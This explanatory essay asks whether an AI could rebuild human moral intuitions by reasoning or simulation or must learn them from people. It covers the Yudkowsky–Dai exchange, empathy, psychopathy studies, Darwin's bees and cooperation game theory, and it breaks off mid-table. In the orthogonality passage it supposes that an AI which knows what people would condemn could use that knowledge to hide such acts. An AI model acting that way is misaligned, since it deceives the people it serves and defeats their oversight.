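# Can an AI Reconstruct Human Moral Intuitions by Reasoning and Simulation, or Must They Be Learned from Experience?

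## What is being asked

Moral intuitions are judgments of right and wrong that come to mind without conscious inference. People have them about promises, theft, cruelty, fairness and family, and got them from some mixture of biological evolution, cultural history and upbringing. An AI has no such past, and philosophers, evolutionary theorists and AI researchers disagree about whether it could still arrive at the same judgments by reasoning or by simulating creatures that did, or whether it would have to learn them from humans. The disagreement is partly real and partly a result of people meaning different things by "reconstruct", "experience" and "source".

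Some examples first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priorism in Moral Epistemology* describes someone who has promised to look after a friend's dog. The dog is unruly, the sitter is fed up with it, and another friend offers a long holiday. Going would mean neglecting the dog and harming it, perhaps severely. It seems clear straight away that the sitter ought to stay. Or compare a man who pushes a stranger into a river with a man who sees a stranger in the river and doesn't bother to throw a rope. The stranger drowns either way, but many people judge the pushing to be worse. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt used a stranger case: a brother and sister sleep together once, nobody finds out, and no harm comes of it. Most people condemn this at once and then struggle to say why. (Haidt took the struggle to show that the reasons people give mostly come after the verdict. Other researchers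 dispute his reading of what his subjects told him.)

Philosophers don't agree on what kind of mental state an intuition is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionism in Ethics* says it could be a belief that the person did not infer from anything, or an "intellectual seeming", in which something simply strikes the person as true. The chapter *Moral Intuition* suggests starting from surface features, much as people can pick out water as the clear, drinkable stuff that freezes at a certain temperature before they know that it is H2O. The definition above works in the same way, and it leaves open what produces the judgment. Oddly, it implies that a machine that reached the verdict about the dog through a long derivation would have the content of the intuition without having an intuition, but the dispute over AI is mostly about the content.

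### The exchange of 2008

A short version of the dispute took place in the comments under Eliezer Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), a list of positions on advanced AI which Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, posted on 11 December 2008 during a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky did not want programmers to write their own values into a powerful AI. He wanted the AI to work out what humanity as a whole would endorse after reflection. The computer engineer Wei Dai asked why he seemed to think this easier than building intelligence in the first place. The space of possible designs for "moral growth" is just as large, Dai argued, the target is probably just as small, and there is less theory to draw on. Where, he asked, are the moral equivalents of Bayes, von Neumann and Morgenstern, and Pearl? (He meant the standard theories of probability, utility and causation.)

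Yudkowsky answered that the two problems differ in kind. Intelligence comes down to something simple, which is being effective at reaching a goal, whatever the goal is. Any system that can learn can therefore get better at it by watching whether its methods work. A system learning morality has no such check. "Morality does not compress", he wrote, and it can't be learned from logic or the nonhuman environment. To get all the details right, "you have to look at human brains", or at least at what he called their causal shadows, such as the words people write.

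To compress something is to find a short description from which one can regenerate the whole. The technical measure is algorithmic information, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Dai objected that Yudkowsky couldn't literally mean that human morality doesn't compress, because only something random fails to compress at all, and morality has plenty of regularities. He also pointed out that nobody had shown that intelligence, under real limits on computing power, compresses into anything a human could understand.

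Yudkowsky then gave a more careful version. He wrote that human morality does compress "in some sense", to an evolutionary process with all its stupidities, accidents of the ancestral environment, and a good deal of path dependence. But rerunning the same Earth would not necessarily produce anything like humans. If life began elsewhere from a different first replicator, he thought efficient general problem-solving would be far more likely to evolve than human morality. He kept to this position in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which states that human values contain a lot of algorithmic information, even in the idealised form they would take after unlimited reflection, because happiness, freedom, justice and the rest have no special reason to reduce to one another.

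The careful version is the better one to argue about. In that version, a recipe for human morality exists and includes historical accidents, but it remains open how many accidents there are and which parts of morality depend on them. The phrase about getting all the details right also matters a lot. One commenter in the thread suggested that people might not need every idiosyncrasy of human morality preserved, so long as the most important values survived. Another asked whether any later nonhuman intelligence could learn about morality if humanity died out and left no legacy.

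Yudkowsky and Dai returned to the subject four years later. The blog Rationally Speaking (2013) reviewed Yudkowsky's essay on how morality relates to logic and physics, along with Dai's reply, "Morality Isn't Logical", and largely sided with Yudkowsky. By then Dai was the one publicly doubting that morality has the structure of logic, so the two men don't fit neatly into two camps.

### Predicting, justifying and holding

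The claim that an AI has reconstructed human moral intuitions could mean that the AI can predict how people will judge a new case. It could also mean that the AI can justify some or all of those intuitions by establishing which judgments are correct. Or it could mean that the AI holds the intuitions itself, so that the wrongness of leaving a dog to suffer moves it to act differently.

Predicting a moral judgment doesn't require deciding whether it is justified. An anthropologist can forecast which marriages a village will call shameful without thinking that any of them are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Morality and Evolutionary Biology* makes the general point that studying moral beliefs only as things with causes doesn't commit anyone to a moral view. A machine could therefore perfectly forecast people's reaction to Haidt's siblings and have no view on whether the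 siblings did wrong.

Knowing what is morally right would also help a machine predict human judgments only to the extent that those judgments are right. If there are moral truths, and one of them requires equal concern for everyone's children, a machine that established this and assumed that people agree would badly mispredict how parents judge each other. People generally treat an intuition as some support for what it claims, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the nature of that support as an open question.

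Holding moral intuitions is different from predicting them. Swindlers, for example, are often good at predicting what their victims will think is fair. Yudkowsky makes this point more generally in his argument for the orthogonality thesis, the claim that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. He describes a system that can answer the purely factual question of which actions would lead to how many paperclips. Connecting its answers to something that acts would create an agent that pursues paperclips, and more accurate answers would make the agent more powerful. The same construction should work with moral predictions, since nothing in it depends on paperclips. A system that knows exactly which actions people would condemn could use that knowledge to avoid those actions or to hide them.

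Some philosophers would dispute part of this, because they think nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without feeling at least slightly motivated against it. On their view, an AI that truly succeeded at justifying a moral intuition would also hold it to some degree, but an AI that only predicted people's judgments would gain no motivation from doing so. This matters when interpreting test results, because a test that compares an AI's verdicts on moral cases with people's verdicts measures prediction and very little else.

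### What counts as experience, and as a source

"Learned from experience" has at least three meanings in this debate. One is natural selection over many generations, which shaped the brains people are born with. Another is cultural history, in which groups try out rules, fight over them, copy their neighbours and pass the results on. The third is learning within a single lifetime, as when a child breaks a promise, sees a friend's face fall, and remembers it. All three could contribute to the feeling that the dog-sitter ought to stay. How much each contributes is the old question of what is innate and what is learned.

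Someone who says that an AI must acquire morality from experience might mean any of the three, and each requires something different. If the lifetime matters most, the AI may need some sort of childhood. If selection matters most, a childhood won't help a machine that lacks what children inherit through selection. The machine would need either the products of selection or a substitute for the process.

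Philosophers who write about moral knowledge use the word "experience" more narrowly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology*, the two most common answers to what justifies basic beliefs are experience, such as sense perception or introspection, and reason. Experience here means experience within one lifetime, and the question is what supports a belief, not what caused it. Even justification by reason can require some experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains a priori justification as justification that depends on no experience beyond what a person needs to understand the claim, and it calls a claim self-evident if it is evident to anyone who understands it. Even if "Breaking a promise is wrong" is evident to everyone who understands it, an AI might need a good deal of contact with creatures who make promises before it understood what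 a promise was.

The word "source" causes a similar problem. A commenter on *Outline of Possible Sources of Values*, a forum post that tried to list everything values might come from, complained that the list mixed up three things: how people discover values, what kind of fact makes a statement about values true, and what caused people to think in terms of values at all. These can differ. The commenter noted that on a traditional Kantian view, people discover their duties by conscious thought, but what makes those duties binding is reason itself, which lies outside human minds. The commenter thought that evolved and cultural intuitions caused human values, and that no facts make statements about values true.

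Arithmetic illustrates the difference between what causes a belief and what makes it true. Evolution presumably played a large part in people's ability to count, but it doesn't make it true that 2 + 3 = 5, and people can check the sum without studying evolution. Likewise, if evolution caused human moral intuitions, that alone doesn't show that evolution made them true or that they can be found only in its record. The comparison doesn't show the opposite either, since morality may be nothing like arithmetic.

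Without this distinction, it is easy to misread Yudkowsky's 2008 position, which is about discovery. He claimed that his morality is "only physically written down" in his brain, and other people's in theirs, so an AI that needs the information has to get it from brains or the traces they leave behind. He denied that things are right because his brain thinks so.

### Four starting points

How much a machine could reconstruct depends on what it starts with. In a hypothetical case, a very capable machine is in a sealed room. It reasons well, has plenty of time and computing power, and can learn about the outside world only from what its builders put in the room. They ask it what human beings think about the dog, the drowning stranger and the siblings.

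Suppose first that the AI has only mathematics. It can develop game theory, the study of agents whose results depend on one another's choices, and prove that under certain conditions agents who keep agreements do better than agents who break them. That looks like the outline of a rule about promises. But the AI can't learn from mathematics that any agents exist, let alone dogs or rivers. It could list possible creatures forever, and humans would be somewhere on the list, with nothing to distinguish them from the rest. It would be close to hopeless at predicting human judgment, but if moral truths resemble mathematical ones, it may be about as well placed as anyone to find them.

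Now add physics and the conditions on Earth. The machine can work out that chemistry of this kind might produce things that copy themselves, that the copies will compete, and that bodies are fragile, so "harm" begins to mean something. If Yudkowsky is right about rerunning the Earth, what it gets is a wide spread of possible species and no way to tell which one its builders belong to. Perhaps most of the talking, social species in the spread have something like promises. Whether most of them also distinguish pushing from failing to throw a rope is much harder to guess. (Whether any physically possible machine could carry out such a calculation is a separate problem, about computing time.)

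Giving the machine natural history without humans, meaning fossils, genomes and field notes on every other species, narrows the possibilities a great deal. The machine would then have evidence that mammals nurse their young, that chimpanzees share food more readily with those who have groomed them, and that inbreeding harms offspring. It could reasonably guess that an ape with language would resent cheats and avoid mating with siblings. But Haidt's subjects condemned two other people, a brother and sister, for having sex secretly and harmlessly. To predict that, the machine would have to get from a private aversion to a public condemnation, and the field notes may not show how.

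A machine with human records can forecast moral judgments by generalising from examples, because novels, court reports, sermons and quarrels contain all three cases or similar ones. Its success would then be weak evidence that anyone can derive morality, since it would have had most or all of the answers from the start. People in the records also disagree with each other, so the machine still has to decide whose judgments it is forecasting. The records alone will not make it care, and determining who was right would take more than forecasting.

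The four main views differ on where in this sequence a machine has enough to reconstruct human moral intuitions. They don't all concern the same sense of "reconstruct", and a person can accept different views for different parts of morality.

On the contingency view, human morality depends on details of human history, and a machine has to learn it from humans or from the record of that history.

On the cooperation view, the core of morality solves problems that any society of agents faces, so a machine could derive it. In *Morality as Natural History*, Curry identifies four main types of cooperation: altruism towards kin, coordination to mutual advantage, reciprocity and conflict resolution.

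On the rationalist view, reasoning can reach moral truths in the way it reaches mathematical ones, whatever the history of the reasoner.

On the simulation view, a machine can gain moral knowledge through subjunctive simulation, or working out what agents would do, value or agree to in real or hypothetical circumstances.

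## The view that human morality depends on human history

Written out in steps, the contingency view goes like this:

1. Human values have many parts, and the parts do not reduce to one another.
2. The parts came from particular selection pressures on human ancestors and from particular events in human cultures.
3. Other pressures and events would have produced other values.
4. So nobody can work out the details of human values from logic and the nonhuman world. A machine that needs the details has to get them from humans, or from what humans have left behind.

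Yudkowsky is the best-known defender of the whole argument, but its third step is much older. Darwin argued for it using the example of bees.

### Many independent parts

Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value* begins the case for the first step with a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake, including life, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, fair distribution, freedom, peace, adventure and a good reputation. The list would be shorter if people wanted some of these things, such as freedom, only because they bring happiness. To test this, Yudkowsky imagines an agent that cares only about happiness and has the power to maximize it. The agent would have little use for freedom, and could make a vast number of brains and set each one to maximum happiness. Anyone who finds that outcome horrible must value something besides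 happiness.

He divides the thesis into three claims: values contain many independent facts, no simple principle generates those facts, and a specification that misses a few of them can miss most of what is valuable. His essay *Value is Fragile* illustrates the last claim with boredom. A mind with nearly all of human value but no boredom might find the best experience available and replay it forever.

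The support for these claims is uneven. To argue that values won't compress, Yudkowsky points out that hardly any 1,000-byte string has a 990-byte description. There are 2^8000 such strings and fewer than 2^7921 descriptions of 990 bytes or less, so fewer than one string in 10^23 can be described that briefly. But the count applies to strings picked at random, and human values are not random, as Dai had already objected in 2008. The better evidence is the failure of attempts to reduce all value to one thing, such as Bentham's attempt to reduce it to pleasure.

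The fragility claim is mostly about how good the future would be if a very powerful AI acted on an incomplete list of human values. An AI that correctly predicted 95% of people's moral judgments would be very good at prediction, even if its errors on the other 5% would be disastrous in an AI that controlled the world.

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) thought that people could not simply list their values for a machine, because they have poor access to them. In one experiment they describe, researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces, asked which was more attractive, and sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the one they had rejected. Very few noticed, and the rest readily explained why they preferred it. A machine that relied on people's own accounts of their morality would inherit these mistakes, so it would also need to watch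 what they do. Some of the other psychology in the paper, such as the effect of feeling clean on moral judgment, has held up badly since.

### Hive-bees and ants

Darwin, in *The Descent of Man*, asked what would happen if people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees. He thought that unmarried women would, like worker bees, "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", that mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and that nobody would think of interfering. These people would still have consciences, and a woman who spared her brother out of kindness would presumably feel guilty about it.

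The religious writer Frances Power Cobbe rebuked Darwin for making brutal behaviour moral, according to the Darwin Correspondence Project. Darwin replied that bees acquired their instincts for the good of the community. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected more gently that a "superior bee" would surely look for a milder solution. Darwin doubted it, since many human societies had dealt with the same problem by killing infant girls. His reply shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee mildness, but it doesn't show that reflection has no effect. Most societies have since come to condemn infanticide, and Sidgwick could have cited them as examples of his superior bee.

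In *Evolution and Ethics and Other Essays*, T. H. Huxley later wrote of the hive, "Each bee has its duty and none has any rights." Many human moral intuitions are about rights, so a morality without them would be very different from ours.

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that selection favours helping a relative when the relative's gain, multiplied by relatedness, exceeds the helper's loss. Relatedness is roughly the chance that the relative carries, by shared descent, a copy of a given gene in the helper. Human full siblings get half of their genes from each parent and share, on average, half of what each parent gave them, so their relatedness is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. In ants and bees, males hatch from unfertilised eggs and have only one set of chromosomes, so a father gives every daughter the same genes. Full sisters therefore share all of the father's half and, on average, half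 of the mother's half, which makes their relatedness 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. A sister and her brother share only genes from their mother, and his relatedness to her is 1/4.

Under Hamilton's rule, a worker ant gains by helping a full sister when the benefit is more than 4/3 of the cost, while a human gains by helping a full sister only when the benefit is more than twice the cost. Relatedness to a stranger is close to zero in both species, so the rule alone gives neither a reason to be kind to strangers. But while an ant spends its life among close relatives, human ancestors needed allies from outside the family, and selection could favour feelings of friendship that extended to them.

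Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use this contrast in *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suggest that aliens related to one another the way ants are might never need a general sense of alliance and reciprocity. They also imagine aliens who were good at arithmetic before they lived in large groups. Evolution might give these aliens an instinctive sense that one individual shares 50 percent of their ancestry and another 12.5 percent, and they might never develop the vaguer warmth that people can feel for anyone.

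The argument shouldn't rely too much on the three-quarters figure. Honeybee queens mate with many males, so most workers in a hive are half-sisters with a relatedness of 1/4. In termites, both sexes have two sets of chromosomes and full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, as in humans, yet termites build enormous colonies. The effect on kindness toward strangers probably comes from the colony being a closed family, whatever the exact relatedness.

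### The ape's template

Yudkowsky and Soares also offer an explanation of why people care about each other at all. Ancestral apes did better if they could guess who was a friend and who was about to betray them. Another ape's brain was very complicated, but the guesser's own brain had nearly the same design. The guesser could therefore run its own brain in a kind of pretend mode, using the other ape's knowledge and preferences in place of its own. Evolution left this mode partly connected to the guesser's own feelings, so people wince when they see a rock land on someone else's toe.

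An AI can't take this shortcut. Gradient descent, which trains a network by making many small adjustments to its numbers, doesn't start with a humanlike brain. The network has no toes and no pain signals, so it must learn about human pain from the outside. It can learn to predict that pain accurately without wincing. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a robot arm. Someone who had seen only biological arms might expect a robot arm to need soft skin and blood, but metal and electricity work well. They admit that the story about apes is a guess and oversimplified.

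The argument depends on a distinction Yudkowsky drew earlier in *Sympathetic Minds*, between empathy as a way of predicting others and sympathy as feeling what they seem to feel. The two developed together in apes, but an AI could have empathy without sympathy, and would then be able to predict moral intuitions but not hold them.

Adam Smith argued that the sight of another person's hunger or cold revives memories of one's own. Darwin objected that if this were the whole explanation, people would sympathise about equally with everyone, but they sympathise far more with those they love. The same objection applies to the ape story. A leaky pretend mode explains why people wince at a stranger's injured toe, but it doesn't explain why they grieve for a friend or enjoy an enemy's bad luck. Something else must make the feeling stronger or weaker depending on who the other person is. Darwin proposed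 that natural selection had strengthened sympathy within communities, because communities with more sympathetic members flourished.

Another reply, made in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (Millidge, 2023), is that empathy needs no special history. Millidge argues that a brain learns a reward model because it receives only a few simple rewards, such as food and pain, but has to evaluate many situations, including imagined ones. The reward model estimates how good a situation is from the brain's internal description of it. The descriptions of "I am hurt" and "she is hurt" overlap, because storing two separate versions of every concept would be wasteful. A reward model that has learned to give the first a low score will therefore tend to give the second a low score too. Millidge cites experiments in which rats refused to pull a lever for food when the lever also gave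 another rat a painful shock. If this account is right, some AIs could come to care about humans in the same way.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Against empathy-by-default* that this effect wouldn't last. Tofu and feta look similar, and people pick up both with a fork, but nobody goes on liking feta because they like tofu. They taste it and learn the difference. Similarly, a brain soon learns that watching a friend get punched doesn't physically hurt, and its reward model adjusts. A baby might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get a hug, but for empathy to last into adulthood, Byrnes thinks evolution must have added something that blocks this correction. He agrees that people model one another by default, and disputes only that they would care about one another by default.

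Byrnes seems to have the stronger argument. Millidge's evidence from rats doesn't settle the question, because evolution could have given mammals a dedicated mechanism long ago. As Byrnes reads him, Millidge answered the objection by saying that some further mechanism may keep the feeling in place. Such a mechanism would make kindness depend on ancestry again. But mammals in general might share that ancestry, in which case a machine with the natural history of every species except humans could learn about it from the rats.

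Engineers can also try to supply the missing template. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) built a learning agent loosely inspired by the golden rule. It uses its own values to estimate what would be bad for other agents, on the assumption that some kinds of reward, such as the negative reward from physical harm, apply to them too. In a 2024 method by Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, an agent that is attracted to green balls can work out by analogy that another agent is attracted to red ones. In both cases a human decided that the machine should have a template, and the method depends on the agents being alike in the relevant way, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny is true of AIs and humans.

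### Understanding without feeling

An AI without humanlike emotions might still understand what people think is wrong, and might even act on that understanding. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, the philosopher Railton (2020) argues that cooperation under shared norms does not require such emotions. Agents must be able to control their own behaviour, represent what others want and know, and make agreements. Loyalty and guilt help humans a great deal with this, but Railton doesn't think every agent needs them. He points to governments, companies and universities, which have no feelings of their own but still make contracts, follow norms and police those who break them.

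The company example is weaker than it looks. Companies may keep their contracts because the people in them feel guilt and shame and want to avoid prison, and nobody has much experience of a company without such people.

In Railton's account, an infant may begin by using its own mind as a guide to other minds, but it predicts other people better once it represents their states separately from its own. Children grasp that other people can want different things, then that they can believe different things, and eventually that they can hide what they feel. So humans also have to do more than use their own minds as a guide if they want to understand each other accurately. An AI would have no human mind of its own to start from, but it could still come to represent people's states in much the same way. Railton compares this to translation, where a system could choose "Where are the snows of yesteryear?"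 as the right English for Villon's line without feeling any nostalgia.

Railton says that an artificial system could simulate other people without reliving their experiences if it modelled their inner states well and gave their goals "intrinsic weight" in its decisions. These requirements are separate, since a good swindler models other people's inner states well but gives their goals no intrinsic weight. Yudkowsky could accept nearly everything Railton says about understanding and still expect an artificial system to give other people's goals no intrinsic weight.

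Railton partly answers this by suggesting that intelligence and ethical sensitivity may be hard to separate in practice. Much of human intelligence comes from trusting other people and sharing information with them, so a mind without any ethical sensitivity might also be worse at learning. He notes that psychopaths tend to have trouble with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. Manipulative people who are otherwise intelligent can do well for a long time, but he replies that they exploit communities that others have built, and that no known community consists mostly of such people. That may be true of communities, but it offers little reassurance about a single AI that humans have already supplied with their knowledge.

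Studies of psychopaths come closest to testing whether someone can understand a moral intuition without feeling it. Psychologists distinguish moral wrongs from conventional ones by asking whether an act would still be wrong if the person in charge allowed it. Most children say that hitting another child would still be wrong but talking in class would not. James Blair, in *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality* (1995), compared ten psychopaths with ten other offenders and found that the psychopaths failed to draw this distinction. They treated conventional offences as wrong even with permission, and Blair suspected that they were trying to show that they had reformed. If so, the results don't show whether they didn't know the difference or were hiding what they knew.

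Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl dealt with this problem in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* (2012). They gave 109 prisoners a version of the task and told them how many of the acts counted as moral wrongs, so prisoners could no longer make themselves look good by calling every act wrong. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he sorted the acts, but some components of the score did, and so did IQ. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to show that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

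The larger and better-designed study therefore supports the view that people can learn moral distinctions without feeling much about them. It is still a limited guide to machines, because psychopaths have human brains and grew up among people who told them off. Millidge also points out that they often have blunted emotions in general and poor self-control, so they are not simply ordinary people without empathy.

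### Universalism and the end of slavery

Yudkowsky and Soares think that complete knowledge of human brains wouldn't be enough to predict what people value now, because so much history has happened since those brains evolved. Their main example is the end of slavery. Christians believed that God had made all human beings and that everyone was therefore equal in the eyes of Heaven, and this belief helped end most slavery. It may also have helped Christianity spread, because Christians who cared about the souls of distant strangers sent missionaries to them. To predict today's values, an observer watching apes on the savannah would have had to foresee this whole sequence. Yudkowsky and Soares would like to think that humanity would have come to universal moral concern by some other route, but they suspect that moral progress was more fragile than that.

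This shows that religion contributed, but not that it was necessary. In China, Mozi taught impartial concern for everyone centuries before Christ, and Stoic philosophers argued that all people share in reason, though neither teaching ended slavery. Christian belief wasn't sufficient either, since Christians owned slaves for most of the religion's history and quoted scripture to defend it. History has happened only once, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody knows how long a society can stay universalist without a religion to support it. People may also need a particular history before they accept a conclusion that a patient reasoner could have reached without it, which is roughly what rationalists would say happened.

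Culture changes some judgments more than others. In the trolley problem, about 80% of Railton's students at the University of Michigan typically say one should switch a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one worker instead of five. About 75% say one should not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. These were informal classroom polls, but other researchers have found the same pattern in other cultures, and it has hardly changed since the 1970s. Over the same period, opinions about interracial marriage, gay marriage and women's roles changed a great deal. A machine with a perfect record of American morality in 1975 could still predict today's answers about the trolley, but it would be badly wrong about marriage.

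Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that raising an AI like a child would give it the right culture, because culture's effects on people depended on the kind of brain people have. Another species, they argue, would have reacted differently to each event, and its history would have diverged more and more from the human one.

They would be saddened but not shocked to learn that only 1 percent of alien species cared about creatures like humans, but they think universal kindness is much more likely to appear in an evolved alien society than to arise spontaneously in an AI that has grown by solving artificial problems and predicting human text. If they are right, kindness can't be purely an accident of human history, and something about evolving among others must make it more likely. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* suggests that people might want to be friends with a species that had independently evolved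 just sympathy, boredom and consciousness, even if it differed from humans in other ways.

### From details to outlines

The argument at the start of this section has a gap between its third and fourth steps. Other pressures might well have produced other values, but a machine could still derive human values if it could work out which pressures shaped humans. Darwin did something similar for bees. He had no moral bees to observe, so he took what naturalists knew about the hive, imagined that bees were intelligent, and worked out what they would consider their duty. A machine could try the same with humans, using fossils, genomes and field notes on apes.

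An AI would have a harder time than Darwin did. He already knew from his own case what having a conscience is like, and nobody could check his answer. He also derived only a rough duty, whereas the contingency view is most convincing about finer judgments, such as the one about the stranger in the river.

Darwin thought that history shaped the details of morality but not its outline. In the same passage as the bees, he proposed that any animal with strong social instincts would "inevitably acquire a moral sense or conscience" once its intellect was about as developed as a human's. Social instincts make the animal enjoy company and feel some sympathy. If it has a good memory, it will feel dissatisfied when it recalls following a brief impulse, such as hunger, against a social instinct that is always present. Once the animals have language, the community can tell its members how to behave,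 and habit strengthens their obedience.

This outline is very thin, because it fits a society in which women kill their brothers. A more useful one would describe some of the content of morality, and even Yudkowsky thinks some of that content is more likely than the rest to arise in other species. He considers it very likely that an evolved alien species would have something like pleasure and pain, moderately likely that it would have humanlike boredom, and unlikely that it would have a sense of humour.

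Critics dispute the example of boredom, arguing that almost any goal is easier to reach with more information, so nearly any intelligent agent should have some tendency to stop repeating itself and explore. Yudkowsky answers that an efficient agent would explore for as long as it was useful and then repeat the best option it had found, whereas humans want novelty for its own sake. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* generalises this in *Losing the Future*, arguing that humans judge the value of new information by instinct and emotion, which is only one way to judge it and not the best. Both sides could be right if most minds judge the value of new information but few do it the way humans do.

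Promises may work similarly. Yudkowsky allows that aliens without sympathy might develop an instinct to keep promises, and that even a paperclip maximiser might cooperate with a partner who could predict its choice. An agent like that could reliably look after someone's dog without caring about the dog.

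## The view that cooperation produces recognisable morality anywhere

If an agent without sympathy might still keep its promises, part of morality may not depend on primate ancestry or Christian culture. Defenders of the cooperation view think this part is the core of morality. Agents who live among others must decide whom to trust, whom to help and how to divide what they find, and these problems have a limited number of good solutions. On this view, human moral intuitions are the solutions that evolution and culture found.

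Millidge (2025) defended a version of this view in a keynote to a workshop about the world after human-level AI. He was responding to the fear that competition among vast numbers of AIs would eliminate every value except the drive to grow and multiply. He replied that human values came out of equally harsh competition. A group that works together beats individuals who fight alone, so competition produces cooperation and the feelings that sustain it. Affection leads people to keep useful allies close, anger leads them to punish cheats, and envy leads them to resist anyone who is becoming too strong to need the rest. Cultures then turned these drives into ideas that people can teach, such as charity, honour and justice. Millidge thinks a society of many AIs might well invent something similar, if certain conditions hold.

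In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Vallstrom (2024) also argues that evolving AIs would face the same pressure to cooperate as living things. His example is foragers whose luck varies from day to day. After a big haul, the last few mouthfuls do the finder little good but could save a companion who found nothing. If the two share, both can survive a run of bad luck that would otherwise kill one of them.

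### What a cheat gives up

The usual model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, a player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does (5 beats 3, and 1 beats 0), so two selfish players end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

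Now suppose that after every round there is a chance δ of another. Each player cooperates until the other defects, and from then on defects for ever. A player who always cooperates can expect 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects now gets 5 today and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is worth it when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so

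δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

A player who cheats gains 2 in that round and loses 2 in every later round, so cheating has no advantage once the players expect, on average, at least one more round. The threat of permanent defection is believable because a player whose partner always defects can do no better than defect too.

Tit-for-tat is more forgiving than permanent retaliation. It starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. This forgiveness makes cheating harder to deter. Someone who cheats a tit-for-tat player once and then returns to tit-for-tat will get 5 and 0 in alternate rounds, and δ must be at least 2/3 to make that unattractive. Tit-for-tat is also not the best strategy against every opponent. Against a player who always cooperates, it earns 3 a round, while always defecting would earn 5.

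This gives the machine with only mathematics its rule about keeping faith, at least with partners who do the same.

### People who don't count the cost

A rule about keeping faith is very coarse, and the contingency view is strongest on fine detail, but game theorists have derived some surprisingly fine detail too. People trust a friend who agrees to a favour at once more than one who agrees after asking how long it will take. Plain reciprocity can't explain this, according to lecture slides from MIT, because it responds to what people do, and both friends did the same thing.

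*Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) describes a game in which a helper can check how much she would gain by letting her friend down before she decides whether to help, and her friend can see whether she checked. In an example with made-up numbers, helping is worth 1 to her each round because of what she gets from the friendship. Letting her friend down would bring her 2 in nine rounds out of ten and 12 in the other. The chance of another round is 0.8, so the friendship is worth 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 to her in total.

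If she looks, then one day in ten she sees a temptation of 12, which is more than 5, and betrays her friend. If she never looks, she knows only the average temptation, 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3, which is less than 5, so she helps every time. Suppose her friend gains 1 from being helped and loses 20 from being betrayed. Someone who looks is then worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 a round to the friend on average, and someone who doesn't look is worth 1. The friend should therefore leave anyone who looks, even if she helps that day. If the friend does this, looking ends the friendship, so the helper does better not to look.

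This works only if the friendship is worth at least as much as the average temptation (5 against 3) but less than the largest (12), and a fair-weather friend is worse than no friend (−1.1 against 0). If the chance of another round rises to 0.95, the friendship is worth 20 and no temptation outweighs it, so nobody has a reason to mind whether she looks. People should therefore care most about calculation where betrayal is rare and ruinous, as in marriage or war, and hardly at all when someone asks to borrow a pen. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, found that people help without weighing the costs partly to show others that they can be trusted.

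*Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) presents a related model of duties that allow no exceptions. In its example, two roommates can each clean either when they have time or on fixed days. The flexible arrangement is more efficient, but if Alice says she is too busy with work, Bob can't tell whether it is true. Under the fixed schedule, missing a Sunday breaks the rule whatever the reason, so Bob doesn't have to judge her excuse.

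In their model, people contribute to a common good and then rely on others' trust. A contribution gives others 0.75 and normally takes 0.5 from the contributor, but in a time of hardship it takes 2. A partner's trust is worth 2. If the group accepts excuses and a false one works 40% of the time, people contribute in normal times only if they value the next round at least 0.5/(0.6 × 2), or about 0.42, times as much as the present one. If the group accepts no excuses, this threshold falls to 0.5/2 = 0.25. People between the two thresholds are opportunists, who contribute in normal times only under the strict rule and cheat under the lenient one. The strict rule is wasteful because the most patient people will contribute even in real hardship, when they give up 2 to provide others with 0.75, but it can keep cooperation going among people who don't much trust each other.

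These results support the cooperation view. They explain distrust of calculation and duties without exceptions, which look like human quirks, by reasons that would apply to any agents who can't read each other's minds. But the modellers knew the intuition before they built the model. A machine in a sealed room could build thousands of such models, but it would have no human examples to use in judging which ones mattered.

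### Seven kinds of cooperation in sixty societies

Curry's theory, morality as cooperation, is meant to cover most of morality in this way. It began with four types of cooperation, and a later version splits one of them, conflict resolution, into four, making seven in all. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse took each type from an existing branch of game theory or evolutionary biology and looked for the matching moral value in descriptions of 60 societies.

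| Problem | Moral value | Societies where they found it (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Helping relatives | Duties to family | 47 |
| Coordinating for mutual benefit | Loyalty to the group | 44 |
| Exchange that others could exploit | Reciprocity | 43 |
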